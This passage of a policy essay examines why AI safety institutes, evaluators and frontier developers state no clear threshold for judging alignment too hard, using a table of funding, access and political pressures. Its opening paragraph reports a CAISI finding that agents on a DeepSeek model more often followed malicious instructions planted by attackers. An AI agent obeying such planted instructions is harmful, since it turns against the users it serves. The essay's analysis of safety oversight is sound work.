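CAISI has said much less in public about how hard alignment is. Its instructions emphasise risks that it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as competition with China. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The finding is useful for security, but it also suited a government that wanted other countries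 to buy American AI.

A government institute that announced that alignment was too hard would create a problem for ministers who hope that AI will bring growth, and its officials would know this without being told. They could still publish what would lead them to warn ministers, since a warning doesn't oblige anyone to halt. They might also have told ministers this privately, in which case outsiders would wrongly conclude that the institute had set no such condition.

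| Body | Revenue that a halt would threaten | Funding | Access to models | Politics | Reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | Most of it, if they stop selling or fall behind | Customers, shareholders and lenders | Their own | Regulators and government contracts | Investors want confidence; safety staff want caution |
| METR, Apollo and Redwood | Little | Mostly grants, often from a few large donors | Companies can withdraw it | Critics see them as part of one movement | They need to look neutral |
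| MIRI | Almost none | Donors who mostly share its fears | It doesn't need any | It campaigns for a ban | It could lose supporters by sounding hopeful |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Government | Voluntary agreements | Ministers want growth and security | It needs the trust of ministers and companies |
| US CAISI | None | Congress | Voluntary agreements | The administration wants to beat China | Its tests must look technical, not partisan |

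### Uncertainty or dependence on access?

Organisations with little or no revenue at stake are about as vague as the companies about what would convince them that alignment is too hard. This points to honest uncertainty rather than self-interest as the reason they don't set a clear threshold. Like the companies, the nonprofits and the British institute are also more exact about capabilities than about alignment, which suggests that they all have the same difficulty measuring alignment.

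Dependence on access could produce a similar result, but it fits some of the details less well. Evaluators afraid of losing access would tend to avoid embarrassing the companies, yet METR, Apollo and the British institute have all published or supplied unwelcome findings about particular models. MIRI doesn't need access and still gave up on its research without having set a threshold. But MIRI is also the only one of these bodies to have declared that the companies' whole approach is failing. Access may explain this, or people who think alignment is hopeless may not want to spend their careers testing models.

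Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the failure to say who will decide and when, since saying so takes no new science. The nonprofits have a reasonable excuse, because they have no training run to stop and a review might only produce another report. A developer can't use that excuse, because it would be the one to stop. It therefore has the power to carry out a decision and a strong reason to say in advance who will make it.

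A better test of the financial pressures may come after the spring of 2027, when Anthropic's staff can give away more of their shares. Some nonprofits will probably accept the money and others, like METR, will refuse it. Researchers could compare what each group says about alignment before and after the donations. If the groups that accept become more reluctant to criticise Anthropic's approach and the others don't, that would be evidence that money affects what safety organisations are willing to say. Researchers would need to account for existing differences between the groups, since Anthropic's staff are likely to choose ones that already agree with them.
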